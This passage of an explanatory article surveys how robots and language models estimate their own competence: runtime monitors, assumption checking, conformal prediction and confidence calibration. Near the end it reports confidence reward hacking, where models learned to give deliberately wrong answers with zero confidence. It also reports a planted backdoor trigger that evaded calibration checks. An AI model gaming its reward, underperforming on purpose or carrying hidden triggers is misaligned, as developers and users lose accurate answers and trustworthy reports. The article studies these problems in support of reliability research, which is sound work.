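This is higher than P whenever c is greater than 1 − P, which means that the rule finds errors more often than random selection would. Even a weak rule can therefore raise the precision of a very accurate classifier, though most of the labels it flags will be correct. For example, if 80 of 100 "bomber" labels are correct and a rule flags 20 labels, 12 of them wrong, discarding the flagged labels leaves 80, of which 72 are correct. Precision rises from 80 to 90 per cent, but the system loses 8 of the 80 bombers it had correctly identified.

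An error-detection rule is easier to understand than a familiarity score because a person can read the condition. But the condition only describes where errors occur, so a rule that flags bombers on snow doesn't show whether the training data lacked such images, the camera overexposed them, or the network had learned to rely on dark tarmac. Running the designed sets of tests described earlier, called locating arrays, can narrow down which combination of conditions is responsible.

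The methods differ in which causes they can identify.

| Method | Causes it can name | Causes it cannot name |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in test | A component that no longer meets its specification | A mistake by a network running on sound hardware |
| R2U2 with SYSAI's results | A condition that engineers tested and wrote into a rule, such as dirt near the horizon | A condition nobody tested, or the reason the network depends on that part of the image |
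| Learned contextual monitor | Context features associated with a controller's failures | Anything missing from the context description |
| Error-detection rule | A recorded condition in which a particular label is often wrong | The reason that the label is wrong in that condition |

R2U2 could also weigh several possible causes at once, because it includes Bayesian networks, which the metacognitive loop uses to infer causes from symptoms. If the aircraft weaves, for example, a Bayesian network could combine the image quality, the steering signals and the age of the tyres to estimate whether the vision network, the controller or the wheels are most likely at fault. In their case study, He and colleagues combined the results of the checks with simple yes-or-no logic and did not use the Bayesian networks.

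For some faults this is enough. A crew that learns of dirt on the lens near the horizon can clean it, even if nobody understands why the network relies on that part of the image. The afternoon shadow is harder to deal with. The time limit avoids the problem, but to make the system work after 2:30 p.m., the developers would have to collect afternoon images, retrain the network and test it again, because the retrained network may be sensitive to dirt in different places.

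## Robots that estimate whether they can do the task

A taxiing aircraft can reach the end of the runway even if its vision network makes errors, because the controller corrects many of them. A robot can fail even when every component works, for example because the route is too long for the time allowed. Operators therefore often need an estimate of whether the robot will complete its task, and they can't get that from the error rate of one component.

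In February 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for systems that could estimate whether they can do a task. According to Route Fifty's *How's my driving?*, a news report on the announcement, the 48-month programme was called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. DARPA wanted learned systems to store their experiences, summarise the strategies they use, and turn both into a "competency statement" that a person could understand. For example, a commander might ask several image-recognition systems which of them is best at finding trucks. DARPA planned to test whether the statements were accurate, but not how people perceived them.

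### Learning which conditions matter

In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) describe what the defence company BAE Systems built for the programme. Their example is a simulated self-driving car with a network that estimates the distance to obstacles. The car has to manoeuvre if an obstacle is within 8 metres. They generated 80,000 simulated images in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

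Planer and Sierchio used a hierarchical Dirichlet process to identify the relevant conditions instead of listing them by hand. This statistical method is best known for finding topics in collections of text. It treats each document as a mixture of topics and infers the number of topics from the data. In the driving system, images replace documents and "conditions" replace topics. The researchers also gave the method measurements of how well the network did and which strategy it used, where a strategy is a group of similar activation patterns. These measurements steer the method towards conditions that affect the network's behaviour.

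Other models then predict performance and strategy from the conditions in a new image. If one of the conditions corresponds to darkness, and the network has often misjudged distances in the dark, the system predicts that the network will do so again. The system can also compare strategies. If the network processes a dark image with a strategy that it otherwise uses only in sunshine, something has probably gone wrong, even if the distance estimate looks normal.

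Planer and Sierchio report that the system scored above 95 per cent for identifying the conditions that affect performance. It predicted the network's strategy correctly in 90 per cent of trials, and in 100 per cent on an easier test that let it give a distribution over several strategies. Its performance predictions scored 80 per cent when it summarised a few combinations of conditions and 99 per cent when it used all the detail.

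These are the developers' own scores, and the paper refers readers to talks and posters for details of the evaluation. The developers also measured the network's competency on its training images, where networks usually do better than on other images. They don't report how many collisions the predictions would have prevented. One of their rules looks wrong. In their example, an operator requires the network to detect 99 per cent of obstacles in time, but the system suggests an alternative only when the network is more than 99 per cent likely to fail. This may be a wording mistake, because to meet the requirement the system would have to suggest an alternative when the risk of failure is about 1 per cent.

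### Tracking the designer's assumptions

Robot designers know a good deal about when their robot will fail, because they had to make assumptions to build it. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues turn those assumptions into checks that run during the task.

In their first example, a simulated robot has to drive through a maze to its charger within a time limit. It has an overhead camera, a program that turns the images into a map, a planner that finds a route, and a controller that drives the wheels. The mapping program assumes the images are up to date and fairly free of noise, and that only the charger is red. The planner assumes the obstacles stay still. The controller assumes the robot goes straight when commanded to. For nearly every assumption, the designers write an alignment checker, a small program that measures how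 well the assumption holds at each moment. In case they have missed an assumption, they also add progress checkers, which measure things like average speed and the share of the distance covered.

The robot then uses its past runs to translate the checkers' readings into a prediction:

predicted total time = t + R × η

Here t is the time already spent, R is the remaining time the planner expects if every assumption holds, and η is a correction factor. For each moment in a past run, the system computes η by dividing the time the rest of the run took by the planner's estimate. It then finds the past moments whose readings are most similar to the present ones and weights each by its similarity. The predicted probability of success is the total weight of the moments whose η gives an arrival within the limit.

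Suppose the limit is 300 seconds, the robot has used 100, and the planner estimates that the task will take another 80. The three most similar past moments have correction factors of 1.5, 2 and 3, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Applying each factor to the remaining 80 seconds gives total times of 220, 260 and 340 seconds. The first two are within the limit, so the predicted probability of success is the sum of their weights, 0.8.

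Cao and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, adding noise or distortion to the camera images and changing the speed or steering bias of the wheels. The number of violated assumptions per unit of time correlated with the time the robot took, with coefficients between 0.778 and 0.890. They used two mazes to build the record of past runs and the other two to test the predictions. They also tested a grid-world robot that had wrong information about its surroundings, and a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks on a table within 300 seconds. They used 30 of the arm's runs for training and 30 for testing.

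In all three tasks, the predictions separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allowed time. They did so much earlier in the maze and on the table, where a camera showed the whole scene. Most of this early accuracy came from the alignment checkers, because they detect a noisy camera immediately, while its effect on progress takes longer to appear.

The tests with sudden changes reveal more about the method's limits. When the experimenters added camera noise after 60 seconds, the prediction from the alignment checkers fell immediately. When they instead damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles, the checkers detected the violations, but the system kept predicting success for a long time. The steering bias was more than twice as large as any in the training runs, so the most similar past moments came from runs with milder damage. In another test, a person kept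 moving the blocks before the arm could grasp them. The checker meant to detect movement in the scene did not work properly, and the alignment checkers alone predicted success. The progress checkers revealed the problem within 30 to 40 seconds.

One fault can violate several assumptions, so a mechanic with a list of violated assumptions would still have to find out which violation came first. Cao and colleagues noticed that camera noise often made the system register a wheel fault as well, because it used the camera to judge how the wheels were moving.

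The checks also take a lot of work to write. The programs that drove the maze robot took about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment took more than 2,700. Some of that code may be unnecessary, since the checkers for the sensors alone gave good predictions with much less work. But the designer still has to understand the robot's software well enough to state what it assumes. The learned robot policies that Wang and colleagues trained have no separate map or planner whose assumptions a designer could state and check.

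For learned planners, researchers can compare the current situation with the training data instead. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes this for automated driving. It represents each scene as a knowledge graph, a network of objects and the relations between them, and assigns the scene a competence score. The score correlates with the performance of a trained route planner on the same dataset. This correlation is useful evidence for choosing new training data, but it doesn't establish how many failures a car would predict on the road, or how early.

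### A robot that asks for help

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction specifies how often its predictions may be wrong. It uses labelled examples to turn any confidence score into a set of possible answers, and it guarantees how often that set will contain the right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in ordinary language.

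Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A large language model proposes four actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five, labelled A to E, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo doesn't assume they are accurate.

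The developers collect N example tasks in advance and label the correct option in each. For every example they calculate a score κ, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little support. If the target error rate is ε, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 19 scores and a target of 10 per cent, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. With fewer than nine examples, k would be larger than N, and the robot would have to keep every option.

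For a new instruction, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If q, the 18th smallest score, is 0.75, the threshold is 0.25. When the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.34, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means. When the model gives them 0.80 and 0.12, the robot keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead.

If the new task comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any position when all 20 scores are put in order (ignoring ties). The correct option stays in the set if the new score is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate.

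### What the guarantee promises

The coverage guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct option) ≥ 1 − ε

It requires the examples and the new task to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Ren and colleagues assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, which meet this condition.

The probability is an average over possible sets of examples as well as over new tasks. A developer collects one set and keeps using it, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too strict. With 19 examples and a target of 90 per cent, there is a 42 per cent chance that the long-run rate for the set is below 90 per cent, and an 8 per cent chance that it is below 80 per cent. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 examples and adjust the threshold so that the rate reaches the target for 99 per cent of possible example sets.

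The target is also an average over tasks. If 80 per cent of instructions are clear and the robot's set of options includes the right one for 97.5 per cent of those, the robot can meet a 90 per cent target while missing the right option for 40 per cent of the ambiguous instructions.

The 90 per cent guarantee covers all tasks, including those where the robot asks for help, so the robot can be right less often than that when it acts alone. Say it asks for help in 60 tasks out of 100, and all ten of its errors fall among the other 40. The guarantee holds, but a quarter of the unassisted actions are wrong, which is probably worse than a user would expect on hearing "90 per cent guaranteed".

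Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so the two methods chose the right plan equally often in simulation, then counted how much help each needed on real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food on a table in several steps, following a person's preferences, and a mobile robot worked at an office kitchen counter.

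| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | none |

KnowNo usefully reduced the need for help, but it still asked often. In the sorting task, it asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials. Any model can meet the guarantee if it asks often enough. With GPT-3.5, an older language model that tended to choose the options labelled D and E, KnowNo still reached its target for kitchen plans but had to ask in 86 per cent of tasks.

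In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87 per cent of tasks but completed only 76 per cent, below the target of 85 per cent. The guarantee applies only to the choice of plan. It assumes that the language model has a correct description of the objects, that the robot can carry out the action, and that the person gives the right answer when asked. A robot that often drops objects can therefore miss the target even if it usually has the right plan.

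### When the conditions drift

Exchangeability often fails in robotics, even under ordinary conditions, because the steps of a task depend on each other. Moving a bowl, for example, changes what the camera sees next. Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole task as one example. They assign it the lowest confidence that the model gave to the correct option at any step, so the threshold covers the entire sequence.

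A similar problem arises in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024). A simulated car predicts where a pedestrian will walk, using several networks trained on real pedestrian data. If the networks disagree by more than a conformal threshold, the car ignores them and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at top speed, a form of the runtime assurance that the NASA aircraft uses. Successive positions of one pedestrian are closely related, so Contreras and colleagues used only one point from each recorded walk to set the threshold, but they trained the networks on the rest of the walk. The networks may therefore agree more about those points than about a new pedestrian, which would make false alarms more frequent than the theory predicts.

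In tests, the car avoided all collisions, even with pedestrians who ran straight at it. Like the thresholds for out-of-distribution scores, the conformal guarantee only limits false alarms about familiar behaviour, so it does not explain why the car avoided these collisions.

Slow change in the world is harder to correct for. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, measured its effect on text classifiers. They collected 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war, trained classifiers to predict which ones users would forward widely, and set the conformal threshold for 90 per cent coverage. With 2,400 training messages, actual coverage was 93 per cent in January 2026 but fell to 82 per cent by May as the news changed, so the share of errors was nearly twice what the target allowed. The share of confident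 wrong answers rose from 2 to 9 per cent.

Coverage also fell, though more slowly, on 36,642 Reddit posts about climate, from 94 per cent in 2019 to 85 per cent in 2023. More capable models did not prevent the decline. On the Telegram messages, coverage fell to between 80 and 83 per cent by May for all five types of classifier, and from 89 to 81 per cent in five months for a small language model that Shakhovska and colleagues adapted to the task. Coverage held on some other text datasets, where the shift they introduced changed the inputs very little.

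These experiments did not involve robots, and the size of the loss could be quite different for a kitchen robot, but the same mathematical condition applies. If a household buys unfamiliar utensils or a new person starts giving the instructions, the old examples no longer represent the new tasks, and the 90 per cent figure has no basis until someone labels new ones. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 examples for tasks with several steps. The robot can't tell from its sets of options that it needs new examples. It may ask for help less often than it should, and an observer can't distinguish this from justified confidence.

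An attack can leave the measured coverage intact. Shakhovska and colleagues also trained their language model on messages with a planted trigger phrase. On clean test data, coverage stayed between 88 and 90 per cent, but adding the phrase to a message changed the model's answer in up to 99 per cent of cases. Calibration didn't reveal the attack because the calibration examples didn't contain the phrase.

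### Do people make better decisions?

An accurate estimate helps only if someone acts on it. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested this in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* with 155 people recruited online. Each had to get a simulated robot across a grid with obstacles, debris and craters. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive itself, or give up. Debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself, and a crater ended the task. Participants lost part of a bonus for failing, a smaller part for giving up, and a little for every move they made by hand.

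Before some tasks, the robot displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The program based this sentence on 100 simulations of the task ahead for one group of participants and chose it at random for the other. Both groups also did some tasks without seeing such a sentence.

Teams failed significantly less often with an informed report than with none. Some of the improvement came from people giving up more often, which was sensible if the task was too hard. The effect was modest. Conlon and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic and the 904 tasks it covers imply about 0.15. They also seem to have treated the tasks as independent, although each person did about eight, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Trust in the robot rose slightly, but not significantly.

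Participants drove the robot themselves more when it reported low confidence and let it drive more when it reported high confidence, and they tended to do so whether or not the report was accurate. The study didn't test statistically whether random reports led to more failures than no reports, which a developer would need to know before installing a self-assessment that may be inaccurate. Even the informed reports may have misled some people, because half the participants had a robot that made random moves about half the time, and the simulations appear to have modeled it as following its plan.

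Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, found a much larger effect on trust, although in a task without a robot. Participants labelled images with each of two classifiers, which could ask for assistance and were both right 80 per cent of the time. One took its confidence from its ordinary class probability, and the other from a separate network trained to predict whether the label was correct. People reported about 40 per cent more trust in the second, and the team performed about 5 per cent better with it.

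Warmsley and colleagues recruited only eight participants for each of the two rounds, all from their own company. The difference from the robot study is still plausible, because these participants saw the classifier's label and confidence after every image and could learn whether its requests for help made sense. The people with the robot received one sentence at the start and had few chances to check it.

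A confidence report made at the start of a task can also go out of date. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) let the robot revise its estimate when something unexpected happens. The robot uses a simulation to predict its position and other measurements at each step. It then calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the observed one. If the simulation predicts a position of 10 metres, with a standard deviation of half a metre, and the robot is at 11 metres, the index is about 0.05. When the index for any monitored measurement falls below a chosen threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task again and reports a new level of confidence.

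This saves computation, because the robot doesn't have to repeat its simulations at every step. In simulated and real navigation tests, the index responded to unexpected observations. The test with people was a small demonstration, so it doesn't establish that they decide better with the updated reports. The new estimate also comes from the same simulation that just predicted poorly. If the robot has slipped on ice and its model still assumes dry ground, the simulation will restart from the correct position, but the robot's confidence about the rest of the route may still be too high.

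## Language models that state how likely their answers are to be right

The kitchen robot's confidence was based on the probabilities that a language model gave to five lettered options, but most questions people ask language models don't come with options. If someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are both right, and the model splits its probability between them, so the probability of one wording is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Researchers have instead tried asking the model to judge its answer, comparing several answers to the same question, and reading the activations inside the network.

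### Asking the model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether models with up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers. The model answered a question. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability the model assigned to "(A)", which they called P(True).

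P(True) was usually close to 50 per cent and poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding twenty examples improved the calibration a good deal, but did less to improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least for questions with short answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it treats as valid and invalid.

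A second measure, P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is the model's estimate, before it answers, of how likely it is to know the answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained an added output of the network to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two-thirds. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18 per cent. This rose to 78 per cent when they put an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had used only questions without any accompanying text.

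P(IK) carried over less well to new kinds of task. The table compares a version trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four tasks.

| Task | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier score | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
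| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version ranked questions very well by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its probabilities were far from how often it was right. On passages, its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50 per cent would give, because it assigned low probabilities to nearly everything. A developer would need labelled examples of the new task to correct such errors.

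### Comparing several answers

If a model has no information about a fact, its answer may change each time someone asks. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this variation to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

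Their method draws ten answers and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model or a specialised program decides. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(C) × log P(C)

Here P(C) is the probability of group C, which in the simplest version is the share of the ten answers in that group. The score runs from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to 2.30, when all ten have different meanings.

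Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example that the method would handle well. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Because each answer forms its own group, the entropy is 1.10, high enough to suggest that the model was guessing.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an ordinary entropy measure that counts different wordings as different answers. These were older open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller for current models. Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. In one case, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others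 to 1 October 1998, and the method treated this as disagreement.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues break a paragraph into separate claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and check whether new answers to those questions agree with the claim. They tried this on 150 claims in biographies that GPT-4 had written about 21 people, and it detected false claims better than asking the model directly. The method requires many more calls to the model for each paragraph.

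### When every sample is wrong

Semantic entropy can't catch an error that the model keeps repeating. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". There is one, but in ten independent trials the model answered 2 or 3. If nine of those answers were 2 and one was 3, the entropy would be 0.33, far lower than for the birthday question, although all ten answers were wrong. If all ten had been 2, the entropy would have been 0, the same as for a model that always counts correctly. Showing the model its ten answers before asking for P(True) might make the problem worse, because the list would contain only wrong numbers.

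*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) shows that when a model's most frequent answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes that answer look more certain. If a model answers a question correctly 35 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 65 per cent, a majority vote of 11 samples is wrong 85 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 samples is wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. To address this, Mouzouni has a person check a batch of answers and sets a threshold by conformal prediction, which again requires labels.

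Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to detect repeated errors, which may come from a common misconception in the training data. In a 2024 University of Oxford news release, Farquhar called confident and systematic failures the most dangerous.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a small model that predicts something from the activations of a larger one. Farquhar and colleagues trained one to predict from the larger model's final internal state whether an answer was right. The probe needs only one pass through the larger model, and because it learns from labelled mistakes, it could in principle recognise errors that the model repeats. But its AUROC was only 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. A method that detects only arbitrary errors did better than the probe, which can learn about all kinds, and Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign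 that arbitrary errors make up a large part of the total.

Oxford researchers later combined the two approaches in "semantic entropy probes", which The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes as a way to detect uncertainty with less computation. A probe estimates semantic entropy from the model's activations, so the system doesn't have to draw ten answers every time. It has the same weakness as semantic entropy, because even a perfect estimate would be close to zero when the model repeats an error.

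### Turning the Brier score into a reward

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence in its answers. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics and factual questions, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets 0, just as a mistake does.

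Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model output an answer and a confidence q, and subtract the Brier score from the usual reward:

R = y − (q − y)²

As before, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model's answer has a 35 per cent chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.35, the average penalty is

0.35 × 0.65² + 0.65 × 0.35² = 0.2275

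If it states 0.75 instead, the average penalty rises to

0.35 × 0.25² + 0.65 × 0.75² = 0.3875

The total reward averages 0.1225 for the accurate confidence and −0.0375 for the inflated one. In general, if p is the chance that the answer is right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model does best on any answer by stating its confidence accurately. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results. The second result matters because a penalty for poor calibration might otherwise have led the model to give answers that were certain to be wrong.

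Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then compared several sources of confidence on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Training reward and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
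|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness; stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness; probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness; second language model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness; probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness and Brier score; stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

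Training on correctness alone seems to have made the stated confidence useless, because the model in the first row has the same calibration error and AUROC as a model that always gave 100 per cent confidence would. Also training on the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The probability of the answer's words ranked the answers slightly better, but a user would have to recalibrate it first.

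The Brier score improved less than one would expect from the calibration figures. The new model scored 0.21, while a model with the same accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 62.1 per cent would score about 0.235. Training mainly brought the model's average confidence closer to its overall accuracy, and did less to help it distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the other datasets, its confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points, though every alternative did worse.

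### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Small changes to the reward formula can let a model get more reward by making mistakes on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared reward functions on three small models. The table gives some of the results for a model with 3 billion parameters, where c is the stated confidence.

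| Reward | If right | If wrong | Accuracy, easy reading questions | Accuracy, hard reading questions | Accuracy, easy DeepMath problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Brier score only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53% | 10% | 0% |
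| Correctness and logarithmic score | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Brier–log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 61% | 19% | 33% |

With the Brier score alone, the surest way to avoid a penalty is to give an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence, and the model learned to do this almost every time. Doubling the Brier penalty has a similar effect on hard questions. An answer with a 35 per cent chance of being right earns −0.105 on average, even when its stated confidence is perfectly accurate, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The two options earn the same when the chance of being right is 50 per cent, or about 65 per cent with the logarithmic score.

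Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. It didn't occur on another set of mathematics problems, where the doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy. Tan and colleagues also prove which rewards give no incentive for such hacking, and the hybrid in the last row is one of them. The model trained with it still lost about 20 percentage points on the easy DeepMath problems, so removing the incentive doesn't ensure that training will reach the best policy.

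Some of this hacking looks reasonable. One model ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a user may well prefer to a guess that is probably wrong. But with the doubled penalty, the model also stopped solving DeepMath problems that it could solve about half the time. Developers have to decide how sure a model should be before it answers, and a reward function can set this threshold without their noticing.

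### Why accuracy tests favour guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare language models have the same effect as a correctness-only reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent tests, including GPQA and SWE-bench, that mark every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. On such a test, an answer with a 35 per cent chance of being right scores 0.35 points on average, and "I don't know" scores none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

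Kalai and colleagues offer this as the reason false answers survive later training, and they explain separately how the errors first arise. Early training fits a model to a large body of text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that the model could use to work them out. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the resulting model to invent answers to at least 20 per cent of questions about birthdays. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance in these cases, but accuracy tests give developers little reason to train it that way.

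"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the test and scoring answers accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. On average, answering then scores better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. At 75 per cent the average is 0, and at 35 per cent it is −1.6.

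Two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and guess right 35 per cent of the time on the other 40. One declines to answer those 40, while the other guesses and gets 14 of them right.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy only) | 0 | 60 | 74 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 65.3 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 60 | 48 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −4 |

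The threshold rule is closely related to the Brier reward. Tan and colleagues show that averaging the rule over many thresholds gives a score for stated confidence that doesn't reward wrong answers. If the weight on each threshold is 2(1 − t), this score is exactly the reward Damani and colleagues used. Stating a confidence of 0.8 is then like taking the same test at every threshold and answering only when the threshold is below 0.8.

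Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to adopt this kind of scoring, because they think a few specialised tests for false answers can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. The reform seems sensible but has several weaknesses.

A scoring rule can change what a model gains by abstaining, but the decision to abstain still depends on the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. If that estimate is 90 per cent for answers that are right only 35 per cent of the time, the model will keep answering at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 1.6 points per answer. Repeated errors, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", may well come from this kind of overconfidence.

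The ranking of models also depends on the threshold, as the table shows. Someone who wants ideas to check may prefer the guessing model, while a pharmacist would probably want a threshold far above 0.75. The right threshold depends on the use, as does the choice between precision and recall for the aircraft detector, so no single penalised score can replace accuracy for everyone.

Finally, accuracy tests don't prevent developers from training models to express uncertainty. The model trained by Damani and colleagues still gives its best answer to every question, but states low confidence when the answer is doubtful. This barely lowers its score on a test that counts only right answers. Such tests do penalise abstention, but they only fail to reward calibration, which gives developers less reason to neglect it than a penalty would. The argument also doesn't establish how much of the problem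 it explains.

### Confidence in recent models

Two studies from 2026 suggest that newer models still have trouble judging what they can predict or answer. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote, 2026) tested how well eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could predict the performance of algorithms that look for cause and effect in data. Each model gave ranges for four measures of performance on particular datasets, and the researchers ran each algorithm 100 times to find the true averages.

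Only 15.9 per cent of the ranges contained the true average. Claude did best, at 39.4 per cent, and GPT-5.2 scored 15.4 per cent, while ranges chosen at random scored 36.5 per cent. Random ranges are often very wide, so the comparison with chance is less bad than it sounds. The study also tested forecasts of how other programs will perform, so a model could fail this test and still give well-calibrated confidence in its answers to ordinary questions.

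*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.2, on 38 types of task. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with the effort the task took, its understanding, its ability, and three emotional qualities such as pleasantness. Confidence ratings were almost always too high, and on hard tasks this remained true of the larger models.

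Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did. For each model, Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared the best of the seven ratings with confidence and found an average gain in AUROC of 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on task difficulty and model type. Some of this gain comes from picking the best rating after seeing the results. But effort was also most often the best predictor when they analyzed each subject area separately, and it remained useful after they accounted for question and answer length. It worked best for tasks that require reasoning, while confidence and ability were better for recalling facts.

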